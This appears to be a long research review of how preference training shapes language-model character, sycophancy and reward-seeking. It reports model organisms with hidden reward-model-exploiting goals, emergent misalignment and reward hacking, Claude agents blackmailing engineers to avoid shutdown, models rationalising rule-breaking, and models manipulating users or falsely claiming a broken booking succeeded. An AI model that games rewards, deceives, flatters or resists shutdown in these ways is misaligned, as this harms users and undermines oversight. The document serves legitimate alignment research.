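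Suppose there are only two candidate characters, a helper who criticises a weak essay 90% of the time and a flatterer who praises it 90% of the time, and the model initially assigns the helper 20 times the flatterer's probability. Each training example that reinforces praise for a weak essay divides the helper's odds by nine, so two such examples make the flatterer about four times as likely as the helper. Each example that reinforces criticism multiplies the helper's odds by nine. An example about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change the odds, because both characters would give the same answer. If raters prefer praise for 60 weak essays out of 100, the surplus of 20 examples is enough to outweigh any reasonable initial advantage for the helper.

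This calculation is too crude to describe real training, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong. There are also more than two possible characters, and the one that fits best might be a kindly teacher who believes that beginners need encouragement. But the calculation shows how much the third premise assumes. Simplicity can give the helper better starting odds, but the ratings change those odds only on requests where a helper and a flatterer would answer differently. Whether training keeps the helper depends on which answer raters usually prefer on those requests. The same condition determines whether a policy gains by predicting its raters' mistakes.

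A flatterer is certainly one of the characters a model can play. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activates strongly on text where people flatter one another, and when they injected it into a model's activity, the Assistant became sycophantic. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to claim ignorance of its confidential instructions would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, and that training it to say it can't share them would avoid this. By the same reasoning, rewarding a white lie because raters like it would also make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

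Their own argument from simplicity is that a network which can already simulate people will reuse that ability when it has to act as an assistant, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. This is a good reason to expect the model to enact some character, but it doesn't show which one. A commenter on *the void* pointed out that many possible characters would produce no bad outputs during training, and that some of these are deceptive.

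A model could even please its users without enacting a character that wants to please them. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn a simple routine that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. Each character could be sincere, and interviewing them one by one would not reveal the drive for engagement, because it would lie in the switching.

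Marks and colleagues see little sign so far of a separate agent behind the Assistant. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as though it were a line in a programming file, which is how a purely predictive model might behave. But the Assistant's preferences also affect text outside its own turns. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and a seriously harmful one, and let the model finish the message. In 88% of cases it wrote the result that led to the task it likes, and in 1% the result that led to the harmful one. The effect held across many variants, while the pretrained version of the model mostly gave the two results even odds. Post-training had therefore affected text that raters would never normally judge, although the preference was about which task to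 do, not whom to help.

### Lessons that spread

The fourth premise depends on traits changing together. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as "collections of correlated propensities", and if that is what they are, training on one trait should change the others. The most striking evidence is an experiment by Betley and colleagues, discussed by Marks and colleagues, that trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed wishes to harm humans and take over the world. In a related but less alarming case, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for a time in the nineteenth century.

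The persona account explains both results by the kind of person the training examples suggest. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, and someone who uses old bird names probably lives in the past. The account also explains why insecure code stops having this effect if the training prompts openly ask for it. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with one praised for playing a bully in a school play. Measurements of internal activity are consistent with this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature that becomes more active in models trained on insecure code and is also active on quotations from disreputable characters. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control traits such as sycophancy.

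In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar spread in reinforcement learning. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers reframed the cheating as permitted, it misbehaved much less in those other ways. Automatic graders scored the model, so the result does not show how far a habit learned from human raters would spread. But it suggests that rewarding the same action can affect a model's wider behaviour differently, depending on what the action implies about the person who would do it.

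The spread is not inevitable, though. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded models for cheating in coding environments and then found flagrant misalignment in at most 0.5% of answers to general questions. They also cite Jose and Stastny, who found that reading documents that present cheating as acceptable did not protect a model once it had learned to cheat.

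These experiments show that training a model on one behaviour can change its character well beyond that behaviour. This supports the argument that training produces a generally helpful character only if the trained behaviour is good. If raters reliably reward flattery, the same mechanism could turn that narrow error into a general trait of the model.

### Teaching reasons and stories

Anthropic tried to use this mechanism deliberately after its Claude 4 models did badly on fictional ethical dilemmas. In some of them, a model working as an agent blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem mainly to gaps in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary RLHF conversations without tools. That training had been enough to make earlier models behave well in chat, but the good behaviour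 did not carry over reliably to agents that read email and took actions. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is direct evidence against the fourth premise for a character taught largely by human preferences.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had refused to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model was poor at judging proper conduct in such situations. When they instead chose responses in which the model reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

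The researchers' best data looked quite unlike the tests. In it, a user facing a dilemma asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. A tenth of the text was enough to bring the rate close to zero, and the model trained on it also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

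In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories resembled the tests, and many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation and narrated its thoughts and feelings. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But the models did not fully adopt the new character. They answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

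These results make it more plausible that training can produce a character that behaves well in new situations. They are less informative about raters, because the training material came from a written constitution and from answers revised by an AI, and the preference model was poor at identifying which examples to use. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. In their experiments, the later reinforcement learning rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described.

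### When later training rewards the opposite

Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules. Three were serious rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were easily measured preferences for six particular cheeses and for American companies. The training combined documents about the constitution, imitation of good answers, and reinforcement learning scored by an AI judge. Afterwards, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did.

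Training instilled the serious rules less consistently. The trained models gamed the score less often than the original model on written tasks that included the grading method, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", but they cheated about as often on one set of software tasks. Two of the three trained versions took harmful actions more often than the original in a test with an AI agent, at 9.6% and 6.5% against 2.4%.

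The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that took a particular form, and penalised them for answering the plain form of the same requests. They gave the original gpt-oss-20b the same training for comparison.

| | Original model | With character training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before the new rewards | 8% | At most 1.4% |
| Harmful answers midway | 82% | 60% |
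| Harmful answers at the end | 92% | 85–91% |
| Harmful answers preceded by reasoning that the rules did not apply | 34% | 92% |

Character training slowed the change but did not prevent it. On other prompts in the mix, the researchers rewarded the models for following the constitution instead of for being helpful. This slowed the change further, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. Reminding the finished models of their constitution restored only some refusals.

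The reasoning in the last row often narrowed a rule until it no longer covered the request. One model classified a crime with stolen credit cards as causing no serious harm because it was not violent. The original model more often treated the request as an ordinary problem and gave no justification.

In the second experiment, automatic graders rewarded cheating on coding tasks. One set of programming problems had tests that contradicted the instructions, so no honest program could pass. On these problems, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and the two character-trained versions in this experiment ended at 13% and 52%. Mixing in conversations that rewarded following the constitution, including its rule against gaming evaluations, did not reduce the cheating. On the written tasks with announced scoring, however, the character-trained models still gamed the score about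 half as often as the original.

Giving reasons for the rules made little difference. One version of the constitution included no reasons, another made the rules binding because they were in the constitution, and the third derived them from loyalty to America. All three models became about equally harmful and argued their way around the rules about equally often. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results on teaching reasons, but loyalty to America is an odd reason to be honest, and Kutasov and colleagues compared good and poor explanations of ethical conduct in much larger models.

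In an appendix, Khursheed and colleagues describe a test that bears more directly on raters. They took the original model, without character training, and rewarded harmful answers only when the person asking claimed to be one of the model's graders. By the end, the model almost always gave such answers to self-described graders and almost never to anyone else. In its reasoning, it usually gave the grader's preference for full answers as the reason to comply. The behaviour also spread to similar claims in different words. The test shows that a model can learn to treat a supposed rater quite differently from a user, and to give the rater's wishes as its reason. It can't show that ordinary preference training has the same effect, because it was one training run with a reward designed to produce this result.

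These results come from a single small model under deliberately extreme conditions. Half of the prompts in the first experiment were in the form that earned reward for harmful answers, and the model could cheat on every coding task in the second. Other research on whether character survives further training is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite studies in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during later reinforcement learning, and others in which a little conflicting data erased what a model had learned from documents. They suggest that character may last when later training does not reward its opposite.

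Lindsey (2026), who helped write the persona account, has since written in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment comes from inside a company that has put unusual effort into character training, and it is a reason not to assume that a character taught in one setting will appear in others.

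### Whether the character was ever disposed to help

A model may have had a real disposition to help even if later reinforcement learning trains it away. That training changes the network's weights, so the new network's behavior is weak evidence about what the old one would have done. Similarly, a clerk who starts taking bribes after ten years under a corrupt manager may have been honest on the first day.

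This defence works best against the suspicion that the model was seeking reward all along. A reward-seeker that learned of a new grader with different preferences could change its behaviour at once, without any change to its weights. Khursheed and colleagues' character-trained models needed many training steps to change, and they kept refusing the same harmful requests when they were stated plainly. We would expect this if training gradually altered a disposition, but a reward-seeker might also need many steps to discover what the new grader wanted.

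One of their control experiments is more damaging. They trained another model on the constitution without its rule against harm, and midway through the new training it gave harmful answers about as often as the models that had the rule. So the rule was probably not what slowed the character-trained models down. A disposition to protect people from harm should have made some difference at that point.

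The reasoning about rules is harder to interpret. It could mean that the models had learned to talk about their values without being guided by them. But people also make excuses when they break a value they sincerely hold, and they would have no reason to if they had never held it. Another explanation is more mechanical. Character training had taught these models to check a request against their rules before answering. The new training rewarded only final answers, so among the attempts that included this check, it reinforced those in which the model decided the request was allowed. The models therefore kept consulting their rules but came to conclude that the rules permitted the request.

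Training can damage a trait without rewarding its opposite. The preference for American companies often faded during later training that did not oppose it, while the preference for certain cheeses mostly survived. A developer therefore can't assume that a helpful character will survive long training on coding tasks, even with honest graders.

Ordinary raters reward helpful answers most of the time, so they put much less pressure on a model than these experiments did. A model that starts with a helpful character would probably keep most of it under such ratings, but learn exceptions where raters consistently make the same mistakes. Like the models that decided their rules did not apply, it might not recognise these as exceptions.

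## What sycophancy shows about whom a model is pleasing

Sycophancy is the best-documented mistake of this kind. Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them, and language models agree with users more than the facts justify. Models may do this because they have learned to please users, because they expect a rater reading the conversation to approve, or because training rewarded agreement and it became a habit. The first two explanations are especially hard to tell apart when the raters who supplied the training data were also the users.

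### Four tests of agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

In the first test, the assistants commented on a mathematics solution, an argument or a poem. They then commented again after the prompt included an extra sentence, such as "I really like the poem" or "I did not write the argument", and GPT-4 judged whether the comments had become more positive. The comments were more positive when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.

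In the second test, the user challenged the assistants' answers to factual and mathematical questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In the third test, the user tentatively suggested an answer. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by up to 27%, and affected Llama 2 most and GPT-4 least. For the last test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 300 prompts that credited famous poems to the wrong poet. They counted only poems that an assistant could attribute correctly when asked directly. The assistants still often repeated the user's error, for instance by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath.

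The first test rules out a simple habit of praise, because the assistants also became more critical when that suited the user, but they may still have been echoing whatever attitude the user expressed. The second test is harder to interpret. People who object to an answer are sometimes right, so some deference is reasonable, and a model may also change its answer just because someone asks twice. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven closed models including GPT-6 Astra, pairs each conversation with a control that differs only in what the user says.

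None of the four tests gave the assistant any information about a rater whose wishes differed from the user's. The tests therefore show that models adapt to users, but not whose approval, if anyone's, this behavior serves to win.

### What the raters preferred

To find out whether human feedback encourages this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice:

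$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on how the two answers compare on feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that best fits the raters' choices. This simple formula predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Other things being equal, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

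These raters were also the users, so an answer that agreed with the user agreed with the person judging it. The comparisons therefore can't show whether people reward flattery of others or only like being agreed with themselves.

Sharma and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the raters were not the users. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of answers, one correcting the mistake with an explanation and the other persuasively endorsing it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. These raters had no belief of their own at stake in the conversation, so their mistakes look more like failures to spot the error than a preference for flattery.

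The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive falsehood above the correction with an explanation 45% of the time. It scored the falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time, but that comparison was uneven because Sharma and colleagues had used another reward model to pick each falsehood as the best of 4,096 attempts. The Claude 2 reward model may therefore have been rewarding detail and good writing as much as agreement.

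### What happened when training used those preferences

Optimising answers against the same reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful and kept the one with the highest score. The selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's suggested answer or repeat a wrong attribution. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both became more common. If the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, this training should have eliminated it.

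The researchers also made the reward model's judgments less sycophantic without retraining it. They began each conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, and the model then made more truthful choices. Its prediction of what a rater would prefer evidently depended on what the user in the conversation had asked for. This is consistent with learning from raters who were also the users, but the model could have learned the same thing from outside raters who respected users' requests.

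A model was instructed to write sycophantic answers about the hardest misconceptions, and an ordinary reward model chose the best of 4,096. About 75% of the chosen answers still endorsed the mistake. A perfect judge of truthfulness would still have chosen such answers about 25% of the time, because the first model had written no truthful answer for some misconceptions.

### Whether models are sycophantic before preference training

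In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues raised the possibility that pretrained models already agree with whoever they are talking to, and that raters may fail to remove this sycophancy rather than cause it. In their prompts, a user described themselves, for example by stating their politics, and then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research into language processing. Larger models more often chose the answer that suited the user, and models with no reinforcement learning did so about as often as models with a lot of it.

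The blogger nostalgebraist disputed how general this was after testing OpenAI's base models in 2023 and finding little or no sycophancy at any size. Some of OpenAI's fine-tuned models did show it. The two results could both be correct, since the companies' pretrained models and data differed.

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but by then the model had also learned from examples of good answers, so pretraining may not be responsible. Pretraining could contribute, though, because in much human writing people talk to others who share their views, and a model that continues such a conversation would predict agreement without trying to win anyone's approval. Preference training could then strengthen or weaken this tendency.

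### From a small preference to a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out which of the two will happen. They take the ideal RLHF policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that endorses a user's false belief and 0 for any other. The change in how often the policy gives such answers is then

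$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive when, among the reference model's own answers, the sycophantic ones have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$. In that case training makes sycophancy more common, and if the covariance is negative, training makes it rarer. (Shapira and colleagues use the symbol $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty strength used here.)

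The same training procedure can make a model much more sycophantic or nearly eliminate its sycophancy, depending on whether flattering answers earn more or less reward than honest ones. Suppose the reference model flatters 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If flattering answers score one point more than honest ones, training multiplies those odds by $e^{1/0.5}$, about 7.4, and the rate of flattery rises to about 65%. If they score one point less, training divides the odds by 7.4 and the rate falls to about 3%.

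A one-point gap means that raters choose flattery 73% of the time, a stronger preference than Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. If raters prefer flattery by 56% to 44%, the gap is only 0.24, which would raise the model's rate of flattery from 20% to 29%. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, the same preference would raise it to about 74%.

How often a model flatters after preference training also depends on how often it did so before. A model that flattered only once in a thousand answers would still do so less than 1% of the time after training with the one-point gap and $\beta$ at 0.5. This is one reason the dispute about pretrained models matters.

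A developer who checks a reward model only by comparing average scores can miss that strong training will increase flattery. For example, suppose every honest answer scores 0, while 90% of flattering answers score −1 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Flattery then scores 0.7 points lower on average. If 20% of answers are flattering before training, weak training, with $\beta$ at 5, reduces that share to 18%. Strong training, with $\beta$ at 0.5, raises it from 20% to 58%, because the policy concentrates on the few charming answers.

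Shapira and colleagues also trace the average gap between the scores of flattering and honest answers to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap's sign depends on the average log-odds of flattery beating honesty, not on how often flattery wins. Suppose a flattering answer beats each of nine honest answers 60% of the time but loses to a tenth 99% of the time. Raters choose flattery in 54% of these comparisons, yet its score is slightly below the honest answers' average, because the log-odds of the one lopsided loss outweigh those of the nine narrow wins. A few excellent corrections in the training data could therefore do much to discourage flattery.

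One test of how often real reward models favour agreement used prompts in which a user held a false belief, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers generated for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew. On the remaining prompts, the reward favoured correction, and the same method made the model more truthful. The theory predicted the direction of change in both cases.

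Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example with a one-point gap, a one-point penalty would keep the rate at 20%. The remedy only stops training from making sycophancy worse. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when a user hints at a belief or an answer endorses it by leaving something out.

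### Training on users' own feedback

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when raters write their own prompts than when the raters are independent. Someone who writes a prompt based on a misconception is likely to prefer the answer that confirms it. The researchers did not test this conjecture, but an earlier experiment shows that training can go badly when the user supplies the score.

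In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the conversation. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model to make the thumbs-up conversations more likely and the thumbs-down ones less likely, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

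| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky first step | Taking the step, which the simulation made pleasant | Leave out the dangers |
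| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

All the models had gone through safety training, and in most of these conversations they behaved well at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking case is the clearest example of pleasing a user without serving them, because the user is satisfied for now by hearing that the flight is booked when it isn't.

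In a second version of the therapy setting, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, while a few, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else proper advice. It also learned this when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible. The forum summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of such users may matter more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. A popular chatbot could easily have enough of these users for its model to learn the same behavior.

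This result rules out a habit of agreeing with everyone, because the model's answers depended on who was asking. It doesn't show whether the model was pleasing the user or the grader, since each simulated user was also the source of the score. Williams and colleagues had not trained the models to reason in writing, but when they asked for reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and did not reveal a wish for approval. In one case, the model had information that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill a particular user, but it decided that the doctors were wrong. Such reasoning could reflect a distorted belief about what helps people, or it could be a justification that had no influence on the answer.

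Standard tests did not reveal the problem. Scores on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests hardly changed after most of the training, and where only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores didn't change at all. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved some scores but left the harmful advice largely in place. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This filtering helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and instead persuaded users not to travel, which the filter rarely caught.

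The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which pleasing users would conflict with helping them. They concede that the setting with risky first steps is unrealistic. Still, they show that training can produce a model that treats users differently depending on what each will reward.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Millions of real users encountered a milder version of the problem in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

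OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' clicks had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

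Users' approval then influenced the decision to release the model. A small group of ChatGPT users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the positive results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. After its release, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

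This is the best real-world evidence that optimising for users' immediate approval can make a model worse for them. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish results for each, so this was not a controlled experiment. The company also did not say what made up its primary signal. It says its rewards measure correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec, among other things, so the restraint that signal provided may have come from outside raters, AI judges or both.

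### Advice that pleases and advice that helps

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects people and how they rate it. They first compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts selected because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

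In three experiments, people received a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct in a conflict. In two of the experiments, participants imagined they had written a post about the conflict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
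| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| How much more they felt in the right after approval | 62% | 43% | 25% |
| How much less willing they were to make amends | 28% | 21% | 10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted them more, and were more inclined to return for advice. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a person had written the reply changed the effect on their judgment. Some described the approving chatbot as objective or honest, so a developer could not rely on users' ratings to expose the flattery.

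The comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery itself. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the other chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants were therefore choosing only between approval and condemnation. Nobody had established who was at fault in their real conflicts, so condemnation may have served some of them badly. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because outsiders had already judged the writers to be in the wrong.

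Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants stated their initial leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without advice. The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. Even so, after chatting with it, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who received no advice. On questions with a correct answer, they also became more accurate. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

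The extra-sycophantic model weakened this benefit, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. This result may still be compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because the two studies compared different things. People may prefer approval to condemnation and still dislike a chatbot that agrees with everything. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide close to the amount of validation users like best.

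If so, a model that aimed to please users would flatter them only as much as it could without their noticing or losing patience, and would include enough real information to seem worth consulting. Such a model could help people a good deal, and its faults would be harder to find than those of the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

### Measurements on newer models

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. More recent measurements show no clear sign that sycophancy is disappearing or getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

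Progress within one company can also reverse. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, where a higher score means more sycophancy. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically clear but small, and Gemini 3.0 returned to roughly the level of 2.0.

Sycophancy also varies with how people reach a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four models' responses to the same prompts, including those of ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in their chat interfaces and in the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. A model that does well in a researcher's test may therefore behave differently in the product. One of the study's measures uses two accounts of the same conflict, told from opposite sides. If a model tells both parties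 they are in the right, it is hard to argue that it serves either of them by a consistent moral standard.

### What an outside rater can protect

The Reddit quarrels come closest to separating the user from the rater. The user wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, but the forum's readers, who are outsiders like most paid raters, have said that they did. Models side with the user half the time, so they seem to be pleasing the user rather than the outsiders.

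But outsiders do not always judge like the forum's readers. Cheng and colleagues' participants were also outsiders to the conflicts they imagined, and they rated the flattering replies higher. The forum's readers decided whether someone had behaved badly, while the participants put themselves in that person's place and judged the advice. OpenAI's guidance for borderline cases in its InstructGPT evaluations was closer to the participants' task, since it told raters to ask which answer they would rather receive themselves. Raters who follow such an instruction conscientiously could teach a model to flatter strangers, even if they would have told those strangers to apologise.

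A developer could instead ask outside raters whether the advice is sound, and tell them not to reward agreement for its own sake. Such raters might protect users better than the users' own clicks do. Their pride is not at stake in the quarrel, and in Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions, most raters preferred the correction when the error was easy to see. They would help less with mistakes they cannot recognise. On hard questions about long passages, for example, people often approved wrong answers that sounded convincing.

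Outside raters have another advantage. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses and can learn only what works on raters in general. Anthropic's early data were an exception, because the raters revealed something about themselves in the conversations they rated. A gullible user whose own clicks would reward dangerous advice is therefore safer when cautious strangers do the rating. Strangers protect users less from flattery, because they may like it too.

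## Experiments that set the grader's wishes against the user's

None of the sycophancy experiments made a model choose between a user and a grader who wanted different things. Researchers have since created that conflict by training models on invented documents about what graders reward.

### A model that learned to exploit its reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model whose goal they knew, so other researchers could practise uncovering it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The intended goal was to do whatever RLHF reward models score highly, even where the model predicted that users would dislike the result.

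The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on about 520,000 documents written by another Claude model. These paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs described a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models across the AI industry. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, however unsuitable, and to German answers that asked the user for a tip. They supposedly gave lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In the story, scientists had ruled out human raters' tastes as the cause. This detail separates reward-seeking from pleasing raters, because adding chocolate to onion soup would raise the reward model's score without making the recipe more appealing to raters.

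Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and held back the other five. To produce examples, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and let it plan in a hidden scratchpad. They deleted the instruction and the scratchpad, then trained the model to imitate the answers. Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for each of the 47 errors that an answer exploited. The held-out errors included supposedly higher scores for Spanish answers that used colour words, and for poems followed by an extra rhyme about the task of writing them.

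| Stage of training | 47 rewarded behaviours | 5 held-out behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Each figure is the share of suitable answers in which a behaviour appeared. The figures start above zero because any model puts chocolate in some recipes.

Learning about the errors had little effect by itself. Once training rewarded the model for exploiting some of them, it began to exploit the others too. These held-out behaviours depended on the documents, and when the researchers repeated the training without them, the behaviours rose only from 17% to 20%. A few examples of the held-out behaviours had been included in the imitation data by mistake, so the researchers also tried leaving out that stage, and reinforcement learning alone still made the behaviours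 more common.

A model could pass this test with a narrower rule, such as doing whatever the Oxford study lists. Marks and colleagues therefore gave the model several news articles and asked about one of them. A different article reported a newly discovered reward-model preference, such as one for the word "riveting". The trained model followed the new preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. This difference was near zero before the model learned to exploit errors. The difference also grew somewhat in a model that had never seen the documents, and the researchers could not explain why. They left users out of the comparison because they expected a chat model to treat users specially, so the result does not show that reward models had more influence than users.

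Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using the same documents. They replaced imitation and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation on pairs in which one answer exploited more of the supposed errors than the other. An AI classifier counted the errors, and no human chose between the answers. The model again exploited the held-out errors. Training it to imitate the high-scoring answers made the held-out behaviours rarer, possibly because of a flaw in how the researchers filtered their data.

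The replication was much weaker on the test with news articles. Haiku's tendency to favour reward models over the other groups had grown by 11 percentage points during training. Llama's grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped. Llama may have learned to exploit the errors it had read about without acquiring a general aim of pleasing reward models.

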